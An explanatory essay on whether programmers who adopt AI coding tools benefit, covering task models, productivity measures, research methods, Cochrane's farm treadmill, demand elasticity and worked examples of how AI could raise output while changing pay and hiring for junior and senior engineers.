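# Whether workers who adopt AI gain from it, and the evidence from programmers

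## What it means for AI to make a worker more productive

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. Programmers were among the first workers to use it daily in their jobs, and much of their work leaves a dated record on a computer, so economists studying how AI affects workers often start with them. The basic question is who is better off if AI lets a programmer do more in an hour.

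Suppose AI cuts the time a programmer needs to add a feature to a website from ten hours to five. Her employer could ask for twice as many features and pay her more, or pay her the same and keep the gain. It could cut its prices, which would benefit customers. Or, if nobody wants more features, it could let half its programmers go. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that when any technology helps workers get more done, prices tend to fall, wages tend to rise, or both, but workers aren't guaranteed a share of the gain.

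The optimistic answer is that a rising tide lifts all boats, an old saying President Kennedy was fond of, which means that when an economy grows, everyone in it gains. For a while this seemed true. Hines, Hoynes and Krueger (2001), in *Another Look at Whether a Rising Tide Lifts All Boats*, note that fast American growth in the 1960s and 1970s coincided with better living standards for the poor as well as the rich. The long expansion of the 1980s did less for the poor, and politicians have since complained that growth mostly benefits the rich.

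The claim about AI is narrower, that the rising tide lifts the workers who adopt it. An adopter is a worker who regularly uses AI tools for the job. A worker who never uses the licence her employer bought has access but isn't an adopter. According to this view, AI makes each adopter more productive, and their pay and employment rise as a result. These two parts need separate evidence, because AI could speed programmers up without raising their pay. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses "rising tide" in an unrelated technical sense, to mean that AI's own abilities improve steadily across many tasks at once, whatever happens to the workers.

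### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists break a job into tasks to work out which part of it AI changes. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, give the example of making a shirt, which takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, marketing and transport. Either people or capital (machines and software) can do each of these tasks. According to *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the theory, the usual rule is that the firm uses whichever is cheaper for each task. As AI gets better or cheaper, firms shift more tasks to capital.

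*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) treats production as a sequence of steps, each done by a person or an AI, and defines a job as an unbroken run of tasks assigned to one worker. When AI changes how long a step takes or how much skill it needs, the employer can move the boundary between one job and the next, weighing the cost of hand-offs against the cost of finding one person who can do all the tasks.

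A programmer's job might include asking customers what they need, writing code, testing it, checking colleagues' code and repairing what breaks. If she spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, a tool that doubles her coding speed saves her 8 hours, a fifth of the week, so it doesn't make her twice as productive overall.

AI can augment a worker or automate a task. With augmentation, AI makes the worker's own effort more productive, but the worker still does the task. For example, a programmer starts typing a function that sorts orders by date, the tool proposes the next four lines, and she accepts three and rewrites one. With automation, AI does the task in place of the worker, who at most checks the result. The same programmer might pass a bug report to the tool, go to a meeting, and come back to a finished repair that she reads and approves. Acemoglu and colleagues make the same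 distinction for electricians. An electric cable stripper helps an electrician install cable faster, while a robot that installs cable does that task instead of the electrician.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, put both into one formula. At a given stage of the work, the useful input is

$$e = B\,h_p + \min(a,\ \varphi\,h_r)$$

Here $h_p$ is the time the programmer spends producing things herself, $h_r$ is the time she spends reviewing what the AI produced, and $a$ is the amount the AI produced. $B$ equals 1 without AI, and augmentation raises it above 1. $\varphi$ is how much AI output she can review in an hour, and automation means that it is above 0. Suppose an hour of unaided work yields one unit. With $B = 1.5$, that hour yields one and a half units. With $\varphi = 4$, an hour of review yields four units, provided the AI has produced that many.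 Unreviewed AI output adds nothing to her output unless $\varphi$ is infinite, which is full automation and means that stage needs no human.

Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that if running and prompting the AI cost nothing, $B$ and $\varphi$ would play identical roles in the formula, since each just multiplies an hour of human time. So a researcher can't tell from a rise in output alone whether a tool augments or automates, and also has to know what the programmer did with the hour.

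The same AI tool can also be used for either automation or augmentation. Anthropic (2026), which makes the AI model Claude, sorts conversations with Claude into five types and groups those into the two categories. It counts a conversation as augmentation when the user learns something, works on a task in rounds or gets feedback. Use through the company's chat website splits fairly evenly between the two, but automation dominates when businesses connect Claude to their own software. The label also depends on whether one looks at a single task or the whole job. A programmer who hands all her test-writing to AI has automated that task and may well be more productive in her job overall.

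Economists also use "augmenting" in a second, technical sense. They traditionally describe an economy with an equation in which output depends on capital and labour, each multiplied by a number for how effective it is. Labour-augmenting progress is a rise in labour's number. If it goes from 1 to 1.1, the economy behaves as though it had 10% more workers, all doing what they did before. As Acemoglu and Restrepo point out, this makes labour uniformly more productive in *every* task, which is a much stronger condition than making it more productive in one. The two senses are confused often enough that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replaced "augmentative" with "complementary usage" in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, their study of American payroll records.

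### How software gets made

Most software begins as a written request. A shop wants customers to be able to save a basket for later, so someone describes the feature in an issue, an entry on the project's to-do list. The team discusses it and a programmer takes it on. She writes the code in an editor, working in each file the change affects.

Every so often she bundles related edits, adds a short description and saves them as a commit. The team can undo a commit without losing the rest of the work. She usually works on a branch, a separate copy of the project that her colleagues' edits don't affect. When the feature works, she opens a pull request to ask her colleagues to review her changes. They read the code, may ask for corrections, and then merge it into the main version. Later, the team packages the project with a version number and a list of changes, and releases it to users.

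Many teams do all this on GitHub, a website that hosts software projects and has more than 180 million registered developers. Its records show who did what and when at each stage, at least for public projects. Researchers can therefore look for the stages where a gain in speed appears and where it fades. Pass-through is the share of a gain in coding speed that reaches finished software, pay or employment.

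### Three generations of coding tools

The first widely adopted AI coding tool was GitHub Copilot, which launched in June 2022. It was an autocomplete tool that used the code around the cursor to suggest what might come next. After ChatGPT launched that November, programmers also began asking chatbots to explain code or find errors, typically copying the answers into their editors by hand.

Interactive coding agents followed in early 2025. The programmer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent finds the relevant files in the project, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. She watches it work, corrects it and approves changes as it makes them. Claude Code and Cursor are well-known examples.

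Autonomous coding agents arrived in May 2025. GitHub introduced its version on May 19. A programmer assigns an issue to the agent as she would to a colleague. The agent starts up on a remote computer, makes the edits, runs tests, saves commits to a draft pull request and notifies her when it finishes. She can merge the result, reject it or ask for revisions.

Demirer and colleagues (who call the two kinds of agent "sync" and "async") set out where each generation enters the process:

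| Tool | Writing code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autocomplete | Augments | No role | No role | No role |
| Interactive agent | Automates, with review | Augments | Augments | No role |
| Autonomous agent | Automates, often with review | Automates, often with review | Automates, often with review | No role |

The table's categories overlap in practice. Codex, from OpenAI, and Claude Code can each work as an interactive or an autonomous agent, depending on how large a task the programmer hands over and how closely she watches. Most people who adopt an autonomous agent also keep using the interactive kind. Any estimate of the gain depends on which generation of tools it covers, because the measured gain in coding activity grows with each generation, and a figure for "AI coding tools" from 2022 describes a different product from one for 2026.

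### What the measures of output count

Researchers have no agreed measure of a programmer's productivity. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures. A typical paper used about five, and a few measures appeared much more often than the rest.

Lines of code are the oldest measure of a programmer's output. They measure little beyond how much code was written. A good repair may delete more lines than it adds, and an AI tool can produce three hundred lines where thirty would do. The count is also very uneven. Before the developers whom Demirer and colleagues followed took up agents, a few enormous changes raised their average to about 26,000 lines changed a week, while the median developer in each group of adopters changed between about 1,000 and 1,600.

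Commits are a better measure because each one is a unit of work that somebody thought worth saving. But some programmers commit every ten minutes and others once a day, so the count works best for tracking one person over time. Autonomous agents now make commits too, so the total can rise even when the human writes no more than before.

A pull request is closer to a finished contribution, since the programmer is telling colleagues that the work is ready to review. Someone who works alone may never open one. It also matters whether a study counts submitted or merged requests, because AI can easily increase submissions without increasing merges if reviewers can't keep up or reject the work.

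Time per task comes closest to the everyday meaning of "faster", and it suits experiments, in which everyone can do the same task. But it leaves out what people do with the time they save, and the task may not resemble their real work. Some researchers time the work with a clock, while others ask people how much time they think they saved. Wittig and colleagues observe that, because of this difference, two studies can often be compared only on whether the time went up or down, not on how much it changed.

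Of these, releases come closest to something a customer would notice, but most developers make none in a given week. Demirer and colleagues could study commits for about 17,300 adopters of Claude Code but releases for only 2,800 of them, because a percentage change can't be calculated from zero. A result about releases therefore describes people who were already releasing software. Releases also vary in size, from one corrected typo to a year's work, and some may have no users.

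All of these measure activity or speed. SPACE, a framework some software researchers use, divides productivity into five dimensions, including collaboration as well as satisfaction and well-being. Wittig and colleagues found that studies measuring productivity mostly leave such things out.

The average of individual gains can differ from the growth in total output. Suppose one programmer goes from 10 commits a week to 20, and another from 90 to 99. Their individual gains are 100% and 10%, an average of 55%, but their combined output rises from 100 to 119, a gain of 19%. Demirer and colleagues report the first kind of figure, which describes the experience of the average user and shouldn't be read as the growth in all software.

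### Telling the effect of AI from everything else

Programmers who use AI may produce more than those who don't even if AI isn't the cause. This can happen through selection, meaning that people who choose to use AI, or to join a study, differ from others in ways that affect the result. They may be keener or more skilled, or work for richer companies. Anthropic gives an example from its own data. People who have used Claude for a long time chose to start early, and many may be programmers. Those who tried it and got nothing from it have left, so the long-time users are partly the people it suited.

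Timing causes a subtler form of the same problem. Programmers tend to pick up a new tool when they start a busy project, so their output would have jumped that week even without the tool.

A randomised trial deals with selection by assigning the tool at random. With enough people, the two groups are alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else, so a later difference in their output comes from the tool. However, trials are often short and small. Many also randomise access rather than use, so the comparison measures the effect of having AI available, including on people who ignore it.

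Without a trial, researchers can compare the change in adopters' output with the change in non-adopters' output. Say adopters go from 10 commits a week to 15, while similar non-adopters go from 10 to 12 over the same months. The difference-in-differences estimate is 5 minus 2, or 3 commits a week. This method removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups, such as one being more skilled throughout. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI, adopters' output would have changed by the same amount as non-adopters' output did.

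An event study makes this comparison week by week. The researcher aligns workers by the date they adopted the tool and plots the gap between the groups before and after. If the gap was already widening before adoption, the comparison is suspect. A steady gap beforehand is reassuring, but something else could still have changed in the week of adoption.

Isolating the effect of AI takes considerable care. Demirer and colleagues match each adopter with a developer who was similarly active on the same date one year earlier, because developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. To account for busy spells, they choose comparison developers who had opened a pull request on the matching date. As a placebo test, they repeat the procedure with two tools that don't use AI. If adopting those tools appeared to raise output just as much, the method would be detecting busy programmers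 rather than the effect of AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues list further problems with comparing companies. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, researchers measure adoption badly, and firms may change their hiring in anticipation of AI before they use any. Adoption can also affect firms that don't adopt. If a company with AI takes customers from a rival without it, the gap between them overstates what AI added, because part of that gap is the rival's loss.

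### AI exposure

Researchers studying pay and employment across a whole economy often can't see who uses AI. They instead use AI exposure, a score for how many of an occupation's tasks current AI can do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. The most widely used scores come from Eloundou and colleagues' *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). People and an AI model read the US Labor Department's descriptions of what each occupation involves and judged whether access to an AI tool would at least halve the time a task takes with no loss of quality. The occupation's score adds up those judgements.

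*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes the limitations of these scores. They cover only American jobs and the AI of early 2023. They assume that work splits cleanly into tasks, which is doubtful wherever judgement and personal relationships matter. They are also unstable. When another team applied the same scoring rules with three newer AI models, average exposure diverged by a factor of 3.6.

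A high exposure score doesn't show whether anyone in the occupation has adopted AI, or whether AI would augment the work or automate it. Programmers score high on most versions of the measure. If hiring in high-scoring occupations falls behind hiring elsewhere, AI may be the cause, but those occupations have other things in common, so a rise in interest rates or a shift to remote work could also affect them together. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who rely on exposure scores for much of their work, call their findings descriptive for this reason.

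## The case that workers who adopt AI will gain

The economist James Bessen, who studies how technology changes jobs, sets out the optimistic view in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs* (2026). AI makes software cheaper to produce, so prices fall, quality improves and companies bring out new products. Customers then buy so much more software that firms hire more developers, even though each program takes less labour. Bessen notes that this was already happening before AI, as developers gained automated testing, cloud computing and free code to reuse. Software output per American developer rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025, yet the number of developers kept growing. He finds it hard to see why another 50% increase from AI would have a different effect.

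The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) make this case in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. They argue that people buy a lot more software when it gets cheaper, and that AI is a poor substitute for the engineer. They describe software work as a sandwich: deciding what to build, writing it, then checking it and answering for it. AI has shrunk the middle layer, but the outer layers still need someone who understands the business and takes responsibility for the result. In economists' terms, the elasticity of substitution between AI and engineers, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is low. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. For example, a team with unlimited AI-written code and one person able to check it can release only as much as that person can check.

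Programmers often make the demand argument by citing the Jevons paradox. As Britain's steam engines came to need less coal for the same work, the country burned more coal, because people found new uses for cheap power. Willison (2024), a programmer and blogger, suggested that cheaper code might likewise increase demand for custom software so much that employers would want more engineers. Rutt, in *Jevons’ Paradox and the Fate of Software Developers*, more confidently calls the idea that firms will need fewer programmers "almost certainly wrong". Beck, in *programming deflation*, points out that economics supports two contradictory answers, since machines can also replace people. Some companies have a stake in the optimistic answer. When GitLab, which sells software to development teams, made the argument, Willison (2026) warned that its business depends on there being more developers and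 that its share price had halved in a year.

Others apply the view to skilled workers in general. AEI's *AI and People* (2025), a post from an American think tank, cites a study by Emilio Colombo and colleagues, who scored nearly 1,000 occupations for AI exposure and found that employment and pay grew more in the exposed ones between 2019 and 2023. This is weak support because most of that period came before ChatGPT, and exposure isn't the same as adoption.

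For a programmer to be better off after adopting AI, the tool must raise her output, and customers must buy enough extra output as the price falls to keep programmers in work. She must also keep part of the gain instead of passing all of it to her employer or customers. While few programmers have adopted AI, she can benefit even if total demand doesn't grow, because she can take work from slower rivals, but she loses that option once most programmers have adopted it.

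Bessen, Narayanan and Kapoor write mostly about demand, and so about how many programmers there will be, and much less about who keeps the gain. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that individual engineers' careers might be rocky while demand for engineers as a whole stays healthy.

### Who keeps the gain

The arithmetic is easiest with piece rates, where workers earn a fixed amount per job. If clients pay freelance programmers $200 for a small job, such as adding a payment button to a website, a freelancer who finishes ten jobs a week earns $2,000. If AI makes adopters 1.3 times as productive, they finish thirteen jobs a week.

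At the old price of $200, an adopter who produces 30% more work would earn $2,600. But freelancers are now offering more work in total, and they start to undercut each other. Suppose the price falls 15%, to $170. Adopters then earn 1.3 × 0.85 = 1.105 times their old income, while non-adopters earn 0.85 times theirs. As the remaining freelancers adopt AI, competition could push the price down to 1/1.3 of its old level, or about $154. A freelancer who still didn't use AI would then earn 0.77 times her old income.

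| | Price per job | Adopter's weekly income | Non-adopter's weekly income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | $200 | n/a | $2,000 |
| Some adopt, price falls 15% | $170 | $2,210 | $1,700 |
| Nearly everyone adopts, price falls to 1/1.3 | $154 | $2,000 | $1,538 |

An adopter gains as long as the price falls by less than 23%. In the bottom row, customers get the whole gain, since they receive 30% more work for their money. The adopter earns the same as before, or slightly less if she pays for the AI tool herself. She still can't give up AI, because her income would drop to $1,538.

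In both rows with AI, the adopter earns 30% more than the non-adopter. A researcher who compared only the two groups would find the same 30% gap whether adopters had gained 10% or nothing. So a pay gap in favour of adopters isn't enough to show that AI has made them better off than before.

Most customers are also workers, and they gain when the things they buy get cheaper. *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?* (Carpena and Galle, 2026) models the whole economy. In the model, AI raises real income by about 8.7%, and real wages rise in every occupation. However, these gains don't come from adopting AI, and the largest go mostly to people who use it little. High-school dropouts gain about 9.3%, while scientific technicians and administrative workers gain least.

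The 8.7% figure is also shaky. Carpena and Galle took it from an experiment on management consultants and extended it to other occupations using exposure scores, and they acknowledge that their assumptions are strong. Their results depend on workers being able to change occupation fairly easily. If workers can't, wages can fall in some occupations even as the economy grows.

### The treadmill

Farmers have long had the same problem as the freelancers. The agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described it in the 1950s and published *Farm Prices: Myth and Reality* in 1958. According to *An Essay on Farm Income* (Levins 2001), Kennedy told Cochrane that he had chosen him as his chief agricultural economist because of the book.

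*Farmers as Price Takers* (Fulton, 2005) explains Cochrane's account of why farmers kept adopting technology that would eventually lower their own incomes. A single farmer is too small to affect the price of wheat, so anything that lowers his costs raises his income. The first to adopt a better seed or machine therefore does well. As others follow, the harvest grows and the price falls. By the time most farmers have adopted the technology, the lower price has cancelled most of the saving. They adopt it anyway, because otherwise they would face the lower price with their old, higher costs. The last farmers to adopt typically have to leave farming. The survivors then have to adopt the next technology as well, which is why Cochrane compared the process to a treadmill.

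Prices did fall, as the theory predicts. Fulton reports that the inflation-adjusted price American farmers received for corn fell by an average of 1.79% a year from 1913 to 2004. In Teigen's model in *Agricultural Policy, Technology Adoption, and Farm Structure*, a US Department of Agriculture report, new technology leaves fewer farms producing more food at lower cost, each making about the same profit as before. Kislev and Shchori-Bachrach argue that skilled farmers adopt first, and that once prices have fallen, they may be the ones who leave farming, rather than the late adopters, because they can earn more elsewhere.

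Cochrane originally thought that consumers got the benefit of new farm technology, through cheaper food. He later concluded that when the government propped up prices, farmers would bid up the price of land, and landowners would benefit instead. Levins gives an example. An acre of corn brings in $300 and costs $200 to grow, which leaves $100 for the farmer and the landlord to split. Farmers compete for the land by offering higher rent, until one who is willing to work for $20 offers $80. The farmers' gain goes to the landlord because they can't farm without the land. Programmers may similarly come to need AI tools, and if only a few companies sold good ones, those companies could raise their prices and take much of the gain.

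A programmer who knows a company's systems has more bargaining power than a farmer, because she is hard to replace, while a buyer can easily get the same wheat from another farm. But most programmers, unlike farmers, earn salaries. If an employee does 1.3 times as much work, her pay stays the same until her employer gives her a raise or another company offers her more.

The treadmill also forces so many farmers out because people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper. If they did, farmers could sell the extra food with a smaller fall in price, and more of them could stay in business. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this difference between food and software when they argue that programmers won't be forced out as farm workers were.

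### How cheaper software could mean more programmers

The demand elasticity is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose labour is the only cost of making software, wages stay the same, and competition brings the price down in line with costs. If AI multiplies each programmer's output by $g$, the price falls to $1/g$ of its old level. With a constant demand elasticity $e$, customers then buy $g^e$ times as much software. Each programmer makes $g$ times as much as before, so the number of programmers changes by a factor of

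$$\frac{g^e}{g} = g^{\,e-1}$$

If $g = 1.3$ and $e = 1.5$, customers buy 48% more software and firms need 14% more programmers. If $e = 0.5$ instead, customers buy only 14% more and firms need 12% fewer programmers. At $e = 1$ the two effects, which Carpena and Galle call final-demand expansion and input substitution, cancel out. They suggest that AI may substitute for programmers, which is the opposite of Narayanan and Kapoor's judgement.

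In this formula, a more powerful tool makes the effect larger but doesn't change its direction. If AI doubled each programmer's output, the same two elasticities would give 41% more programmers or 29% fewer. So people who agree about how good AI is can still disagree about whether it will create jobs. The formula assumes that every program still takes some human labour. If AI could do the whole job alone, programmers would gain nothing from growing demand for software, however large it became.

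The formula also holds wages fixed, so all the benefit to programmers comes as extra jobs. If it takes years to train a programmer, firms competing for the existing ones would push up their pay instead. With a low elasticity, programmers would compete for too little work and pay would fall.

The assumption that labour is the only cost matters a lot. Suppose programmers' wages are half the cost of a product, and servers, sales and administration are the other half. If AI makes programmers 1.3 times as productive and the other costs per unit don't change, the price falls by 11.5%, rather than the 23% it would fall if labour were the only cost. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 20% more, which isn't enough to keep all the programmers busy, so their number falls by about 8%. Employment would grow only if the elasticity were above 2.1. If a company faces little competition and doesn't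 cut its price, it can make the same amount of software with 23% fewer programmers.

AI lets a company produce more software but also reduces the labour needed for what it already makes. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, measured the net effect at large firms. They found that GitHub Copilot cut technical hiring by 29% within a year at firms that adopted it because of a scheduled contract review, so at least at first, extra demand there didn't make up for the labour saved.

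### How much more software people would buy

Bessen infers that demand for software is elastic from how fast the industry has grown. American software output, adjusted for price changes, has risen by about 9.3% a year, while output per developer rose by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Since output grew faster than productivity, firms needed more developers. Neither Bessen nor Narayanan and Kapoor estimate the elasticity directly.

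Bessen's figures show that demand for software has grown faster than programmers' productivity for two decades, which is good for programmers if it continues, but they don't show how much of that demand came from falling prices. Dividing the 9.3% growth in purchases by productivity growth of about 4% gives an elasticity a little above 2, but only if cheaper programming caused the whole increase. Over the same period people bought smartphones, businesses moved online and incomes grew, all of which would have increased demand for software even at a constant price. If the true elasticity were 0.5, a 4% annual fall in price would explain only about 2 points of the 9.3. In that case AI could still reduce the number of programming jobs, because making programmers more productive doesn't create new sources of demand like smartphones.

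Narayanan and Kapoor argue that demand for software, unlike demand for food, is nowhere near its limit, if there is one. The amount of software has grown a millionfold, and a modern car runs on something like a hundred million lines of code. But much of this growth probably happened because computers became cheaper and smaller, since nobody would have put that much code in a car when a computer filled a room.

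Demand can also be elastic for a long time and then become inelastic. Bessen gives the example of cloth, where machines eliminated most of the labour needed to make it during the nineteenth century. The price fell so far and people bought so much more that the textile industry kept adding workers for decades. By the mid-twentieth century people had plenty of clothes, and lower prices no longer increased sales much. Steel and cars followed a similar path. He accepts that software could eventually do the same, but doesn't expect it soon.

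Recent evidence on what customers are buying is mixed. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) finds that purchased software's share of American business investment has grown since coding agents arrived. But it also cites a McKinsey survey of organisations in which 32% of respondents said they had decided against buying at least one piece of software because they could build it themselves with coding agents. The survey doesn't show how much money was involved or whether the homemade tools worked well.

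If customers build their own tools, people could use far more software without hiring many more programmers. An accountant who gets an AI agent to write a program for checking invoices adds to the world's software, but she may also save her company from paying a programmer to write it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that customers will build much of their own software. Earlier languages such as COBOL and SQL were also supposed to let non-programmers do this, and it never happened. They think the hard part is making good decisions and taking responsibility for the result, rather than learning the language. That was a fair lesson from COBOL, but people using COBOL still had to write the code themselves, whereas an AI agent can write it for them.

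### Whether workers would have time to adapt

Even a worker who will eventually gain from AI needs time to learn the tools or move to different tasks. How much time she has depends partly on how AI improves. Mertens and colleagues, at the MIT FutureTech research group, describe two ways this could happen. In a "crashing wave", AI nearly always fails at tasks above a certain length until a new model suddenly handles them. In a "rising tide", AI gets a little better at short and long tasks alike.

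To find out which is happening, they started from the US Labor Department's list of the tasks in each occupation. An AI model picked out 11,768 of the 18,786 tasks as ones where AI could save at least 10% of the time. Another model wrote realistic examples of each of these tasks, and 41 AI models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them in up to 700 words.

The researchers then recruited Americans with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each worker confirmed that the example was realistic, estimated how long it would take a person, and rated five answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

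Workers judged 60% of the answers good enough to use as they were. About 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. To see how success depends on the length of a task, the researchers fitted the equation

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta \log_{10} T$$

where $p$ is the chance that an answer is good enough and $T$ is the time the task would take a person. A strongly negative $\beta$ means that success collapses as tasks get longer, as it would with a crashing wave. They found a $\beta$ of only −0.27. If AI succeeds at 60% of tasks of one length, it succeeds at about 53% of tasks ten times as long. Newer models did better by a similar amount at every length. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models went from about 60% success in the spring of 2024 to over 70% by the summer of 2025.

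This kind of progress gives workers some warning. A programmer who notices that AI now writes most of her tests correctly can start spending more time on design before it writes all of them correctly. Companies can retrain people, and universities can change what they teach. Adoption is slower still, because a company has to connect AI to its systems and give it the information that the survey supplied in each question. Mertens and colleagues think governments have several years to prepare.

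Programmers may get less warning than most workers. The survey used self-contained questions with short written answers, so it couldn't include a task such as finding a fault in a project with hundreds of files. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has studied longer software and research tasks, and its data give a $\beta$ of −1.08. On that curve, a model that succeeds at 60% of tasks of one length succeeds at only about 34% of tasks ten times as long, which looks much more like a crashing wave. Mertens and colleagues think the curve is steeper mainly because METR's tasks tend to have definite right answers, such as identifying a subtle bug. Programmers do a lot of that kind of work. But the survey's $\beta$ for computer and mathematical jobs was −0.29, close to the average for all jobs.

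Gradual improvement also fits the view that AI will replace skilled workers. In the survey, a score from 4 to 6 meant an answer was useful but a person had to correct it, while a 7 meant it needed no correction. As scores rise, AI goes from helping a worker with a task to doing it without her. Because AI is improving at so many tasks at once, she also has fewer other kinds of work to move to.

AI is improving quickly compared with the time it takes to learn a profession. The share of tasks at which AI fails has been halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that continued, a student who started a four-year degree when AI failed at 30% of tasks would graduate when it failed at about 10%. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030, but they consider this an upper bound because the growth in computing power behind recent progress may slow.

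## The case that AI will replace skilled workers

People who expect AI to replace skilled workers argue that it will do so much of the work that employers will need fewer skilled people, or will pay less for their skill. In the strongest version of the argument, AI will also do most of the new work those people might otherwise have moved into. People who hold these views don't usually deny that AI makes programmers faster.

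### How output can rise while pay falls

Acemoglu and Restrepo use a task model that separates three effects of automation. In the displacement effect, a machine takes over a task, and the income from that task goes to the machine's owner instead of a worker. In the productivity effect, the machine makes the product cheaper, so customers buy more, which creates more work in the tasks that people still do. Third, new tasks may appear that people do better than machines. In this model, automation always reduces labour's share of income, but it reduces total demand for labour only if the displacement effect outweighs the productivity effect.

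Suppose a team of ten programmers sells features to other companies. Each feature takes 100 hours, 60 for writing code and 40 for planning and checking. Each programmer works 2,000 hours a year, so the team finishes 200 features. It sells them for $5,000 each and has no other costs, so everyone earns $100,000. Then an AI tool starts writing the code for $600 per feature. Each feature now needs 40 hours of human work, so the team can finish 500 a year. If the programmers can't easily change occupation, all ten stay, and the price falls until customers buy all 500.

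| | Before AI | With AI, customers spend the same | With AI, customers spend 50% more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Features a year | 200 | 500 | 500 |
| Price per feature | $5,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Total revenue | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Payments for AI | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Pay per programmer | $100,000 | $70,000 | $120,000 |
| Labour's share of revenue | 100% | 70% | 80% |

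In the middle column, each programmer produces two and a half times as much as before but earns 30% less. In the last column, pay rises, though labour's share still falls. Pay stays at $100,000 only if customers spend $1.3 million, which requires a demand elasticity of about 1.4, compared with 1 when AI was free.

An AI tool that is only slightly cheaper than a person can do workers more harm than a very cheap one. At the old wage, the 60 hours of coding cost $3,000. If the tool cost $2,900 per feature, the feature's price would fall by 2% and customers would buy hardly any more features, but programmers would still lose most of their work.

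New tasks don't always arrive fast enough to make up for the work that automation displaces. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slow growth of American employment in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth.

### Which tasks AI takes over

The economists Autor and Thompson, in *Expertise* (2025), argue that automation's effect on pay depends on which tasks it takes over as well as how many. They compare two office jobs that computers changed between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks' pay rose by 39% after inflation, while their number fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13%, while their number grew by 175%.

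In their model, a worker must be able to do every task in her job that a machine doesn't do. Experts can do the easy tasks as well as the hard ones, but beginners can do only the easy ones. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, which left clerks with the harder work of reconciling accounts and solving problems. Fewer people could do the job, so it paid more. For inventory clerks, scanners and computers took over tracking and price calculations, the skilled part of the job, and left them to count stock and fill shelves. Many more people could do that, so pay fell.

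Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 American occupations. They treated a task as expert if its description used rare words specific to a particular field. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread between occupations, pay rose by about 18%. Employment fell, as the model predicts. However, the model assumes a demand elasticity above 1, and Autor and Thompson acknowledge that there may be fewer accounting clerks simply because companies didn't need any more bookkeeping.

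*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) applies the model to software. For senior engineers, routine debugging and standard code are the easy part of the job. If AI does them, seniors can spend more time on design and difficult problems, and their pay will probably rise. For juniors, writing working code is the part that takes expertise. If AI does that, the model predicts lower starting pay but possibly more jobs, because people who know what they want to build can enter the field without deep technical skills. For example, a company might hire a former warehouse manager to build its stock-control software with AI.

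AI can make a programmer's skill less valuable without eliminating her job. Senior programmers' advantage may be temporary, since it lasts only while AI is limited to the easier tasks. Autor and Thompson point to chess, where for a brief period a person working with a computer could beat either one alone. Computers then improved so much that the human partner no longer helped.

The prediction for juniors doesn't match what has happened so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employers have hired fewer young people in exposed occupations but changed base pay little. One possible reason is that juniors are losing too many of their tasks. Autor and Thompson find that occupations tend to shrink when they lose tasks overall, which could outweigh the effect of the job becoming easier to enter.

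### Why juniors might be hit first

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing codified knowledge than tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge is what people have written down, for example in textbooks and manuals. Tacit knowledge comes from practice and is hard to put into words. A new graduate may know the standard way to store customer records in a database. Her senior colleague knows this too, and has a feeling that a small change to the billing system will cause trouble at the end of the month, because similar changes have before.

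AI models are trained on enormous amounts of text and code, in which textbook answers appear many times. Junior workers mostly offer knowledge that has been written down, and companies have traditionally given them small tasks that are easy to check. Senior workers can use AI for those tasks and apply their experience to the result.

But tacit knowledge may not protect senior engineers for long. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that people know more than they can tell. This used to limit automation, because a programmer had to spell out every step for the computer. Modern AI learns from examples, so Autor and Thompson think it has arguably overcome the problem. Much of a senior engineer's judgement leaves a record that AI could learn from, such as her comments on colleagues' code or the changes she undid. It would be harder for AI to learn things that nobody recorded, such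 as a customer's complaints about the product over lunch.

Replacing juniors could also create a shortage of seniors later. A company can hire people who gained their experience elsewhere, but this can't work if every company does it. Autor and Thompson expect apprenticeships or something like medical residencies to fill the gap if enough entry-level work disappears. But if AI could do senior work before the shortage arrived, companies would have little reason to pay for the training.

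### Agents that finish whole assignments

An autonomous coding agent takes the same assignments as a junior programmer and also returns a pull request, so an employer can compare their costs directly.

An AI agent can be much less reliable than a junior programmer and still be cheaper. Suppose a junior who costs $60 an hour takes five hours to fix a bug, and a senior who costs $100 an hour spends half an hour reviewing the fix, for a total of $350. An agent attempts the same fix for $10, but the senior takes an hour to review it because she trusts the agent less, so each attempt costs $110. Even if she has to throw away half the attempts, a successful fix costs $220 on average.

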